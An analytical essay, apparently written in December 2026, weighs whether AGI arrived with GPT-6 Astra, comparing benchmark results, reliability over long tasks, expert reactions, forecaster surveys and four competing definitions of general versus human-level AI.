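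In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman calls AGI "almost this blurry thing" and recalls that OpenAI once expected a moment that everyone would recognise. He cares whether a system can learn from its user and adapt, but not whether it does so by changing its weights or by writing notes. He thinks notes have worked "unreasonably" well. His other main reason for excitement is that Astra can operate a computer through the screen, keyboard and mouse. Earlier models needed a special connection to each program, and many programs had none.

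Oddly, few of the replies discussed this real gain in breadth. Most were about the missing definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But Marcus doesn't dismiss the model. On a physics forum, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes Marcus's first reaction that Astra looked "pretty impressive" and was reportedly a genuine advance. Marcus also felt vindicated, because Astra builds explicit symbolic models of a problem, an approach he had urged AI researchers to take for years.

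Marcus would rather use a list that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up for a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. It has ten very different tasks, and they agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks range from learning a new video game within a few hours to writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel. Forrester, a consultancy, complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. This is a fair criticism, since hardly anybody alive could do eight of the ten. The list also includes no manual work, so a machine could pass and still not be human-level by Nilsson's standard.

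Forrester concludes that AGI is here but "just barely competent". This sounds like the general intelligence below human level that the argument for "AGI first" predicts. But Forrester's first stage of AGI only has to be effective "within a specific domain and under close supervision", a criterion that many narrow systems would meet.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is very probably right, but this is an objection to calling Astra human-level, not to calling it general. An eight-year-old can't do most things that Astra can, yet eight-year-olds have general intelligence. Goertzel distinguishes generality from human-level ability. He finds Astra fast but uncreative, and he told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

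### An uneven model

AGI Society, which represents the research community that took up the term in the 2000s, responded to Brockman and Huang by comparing Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. It found that none of them is generally accepted. The older proposals include Nilsson's employment test and the coffee test of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For two others, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models in its table. On some of the proposed dimensions, nobody had directly evaluated Astra.

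OpenAI's own results for Astra vary a great deal:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, working from a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

In 2023, the best models made mistakes in arithmetic. Three years later, a model could solve nearly all of a test on which most people would score zero, but it failed more than half of AutomationBench.

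However, the column doesn't rank Astra against people. If office workers would score 90% on AutomationBench, Astra is far below them, but if they would score 30%, it is already ahead. Astra's success varies widely between tests, but without human results for each one, we can't tell where it crosses human level. The profile proposed by Burnell and colleagues would fill this gap.

Astra's reliability is another sign of unevenness. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) ("GPT-6 is much more capable, but the industry still has no consensus on AGI") puts the length of work Astra can do alone at 12 hours for a 50% chance of success and 70 minutes for an 80% chance.

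Some fall is inevitable, because a longer job offers more chances to go wrong. But we can work out how large it would be if Astra's mistakes came at a constant rate. A 50% chance of getting through 12 hours would then mean an 80% chance of getting through

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 3.9 \text{ hours.}$$

The actual figure is less than a third of that, most likely because Astra regularly fails certain kinds of short job while completing some very long ones. An employer can work around a colleague who is slow at everything more easily than one who is brilliant but fails unpredictably. Huxiu also describes a San Francisco shop run by an AI on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

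AGI Society also raises the question of whose abilities we are counting. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model found the proof, which is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but Astra can be credited only with formalising and verifying it.

The same caution applies to physical work, which none of the scores in the table measures. Waymo's cars drive themselves, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 can control a humanoid robot, but these are not the systems that do the mathematics. If we credit "AI" with the best result from any machine, we are again describing a bundle of separate systems. Even that bundle would struggle with Nilsson's list, because working as a roofer's helper or a home health aide requires much more than controlling a humanoid robot.

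Newer models are still uneven in what they can do. Even the strongest models released in November did noticeably worse at ARC Prize's games without their developers' harnesses.

### Four definitions and the current models

Whether AGI has arrived depends heavily on which definition we apply to these systems.

| What AGI requires | December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: a wide range of problems, at any useful level | Met | The best models can usefully attempt most work that people do through text, pictures or a computer, including tasks first described in the prompt |
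| Learning new skills as efficiently as people | Partly met | GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in unfamiliar games, but models don't build up skill over months as people do |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not met | Models excel at mathematics and much programming, but Astra failed over 40% of Agents' Last Exam, and a large share of work is physical |
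| Matching people at everything | Not met | Physical work and lasting learning are both clear gaps, and one gap is enough to fail |

Chen and colleagues argue that Hawking's case counts against making physical skill a requirement for generality. People have physical skills, but it is much less clear that a mind needs them to be general. If real breadth did include using one's hands, a model confined to a computer would be only partly general, and someone could object to the first row on those grounds.

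The second row is the hardest to mark. Astra learned the games quickly, as measured by ARC Prize's count of actions, but games are much more clearly defined than a new job, and they don't require remembering what was learned a year later. Forrester says Astra's learning "dies with the run", while Brockman would presumably point to the notes that agents keep between sessions, so the row is marked "Partly" to allow for both views.

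The third row uses the definition in OpenAI's charter, and there is little evidence on whether AI meets it. OpenAI has a test called GDPval that compares models with professionals on real work tasks, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the company reported no GDPval result for Astra. Even a very good result would have covered only desk work. Investors don't seem to expect an economic revolution soon. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' view that explosive growth from AI should show up in real interest rates. (People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save.) But interest rates are evidence only of what investors expect, and investors can be wrong.

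Some critics think the economic definition can't be fixed. The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, considers a careful version, in which an AGI does 90% of economically important desk tasks about as well and as cheaply as an average professional. He objects that technology keeps changing which tasks are important. Monks once copied manuscripts by hand, and typesetters had good jobs before desktop publishing. By this definition, he says, civilisation has reached AGI several times. A list of tasks fixed at January 2025 would be out of date within a year, and nobody could run a test that covered every job people will ever invent.

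This problem is less serious than it looks, because a list of jobs from a fixed date is enough to judge which milestone came first. A machine that could do 90% of the desk work of January 2025 would be a landmark whatever work people did afterwards. The printing press didn't come close to that, because it did only one job on the list. Testers can't test a machine on every job that has yet to be invented, but they can sample new tasks as they appear, which amounts to measuring the machine's ability to learn.

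Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the definition contains a value judgment, because wages and regulation help determine which work counts as valuable. Unpaid care for a relative, for example, is worth nothing by this measure. That is a good reason not to use economic value as a measure of intelligence, though it remains a sensible measure of economic impact.

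### How long forecasters expect the gap to be

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. If general AI arrived with the models of 2023, it came 27 years before the experts' median date and 24 years before the superforecasters'.

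The real gap could be longer or shorter. The question's standard is well above a typical worker, so AI might match ordinary professionals years earlier, but the standard leaves out physical work, which human-level AI on Nilsson's list would have to include. The question also assumes that AI will meet the standard this century, which makes the forecast dates earlier. If a forecaster sees a 20% chance that it won't, the overall chance reaches 50% only when the chance under that assumption reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That date is later than the median she gives. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before Astra existed.

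An older survey shows how much such gaps can depend on wording. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and when this would be true of every *occupation*. They gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and the second by 2116. If the questions are taken literally, the 69-year gap makes no sense, because occupations consist of tasks. The researchers probably pictured a whole job when they read "occupation", including its difficult customers and responsibilities, and something short and well defined when they read "task". The dates were also unstable, since the same questions had produced 2060 and 2164 a year earlier.

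Events since then fit the intuition behind those answers better than their logic. AI has quickly taken on individual tasks, including mathematics that no person had managed, but has been slower to replace whole jobs. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. The same article reports that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than expected, so AI's effect on jobs may vary greatly between groups of workers.

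### What the record supports

If AGI means breadth at a useful level, it arrived before human-level AI. The models of 2023 were already broad but clearly worse than people at most skilled work, and the models of December 2026 still don't match people at everything. The definition partly guaranteed this order, but it didn't determine how AI would develop. Broad but rather weak systems appeared early, and most of the improvement since has been in how well they do things. Companies could instead have built one expert program after another until they had covered every job, and only then found a way to make a single system general.

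The order is less certain if AGI means learning as efficiently as people. Machines have already done this in one narrow setting, Astra's games, while failing at plenty of ordinary work. That is a good reason to think they will reach this standard before they match people at every existing job. But long, untidy learning on the job might be the last human ability that AI acquires, in which case a machine could match people at every task on a fixed list first.

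On the economic definition, neither AGI nor human-level AI has arrived. A machine could meet that definition of AGI by outperforming people at most economically valuable work while remaining bad at the rest, so AGI could easily come first in this sense too, though nothing in the record so far establishes that it will. Hendrycks and colleagues define the two as a single milestone, so on their definition neither can come first.

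*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* examines the common picture of a single scale on which AI climbs past animals and then people. In that picture, narrow AI ranks below us even when it beats us at its one task. Astra has no sensible place on such a scale. It is far better than nearly everyone at mathematics but may be worse than an eight-year-old at something trivial, and neither Astra nor any earlier model was ever about as capable as a person overall. "Before human-level AI" is therefore best understood as a claim about when the last gaps between AI and people will close, and for physical work that could still be a long time away.
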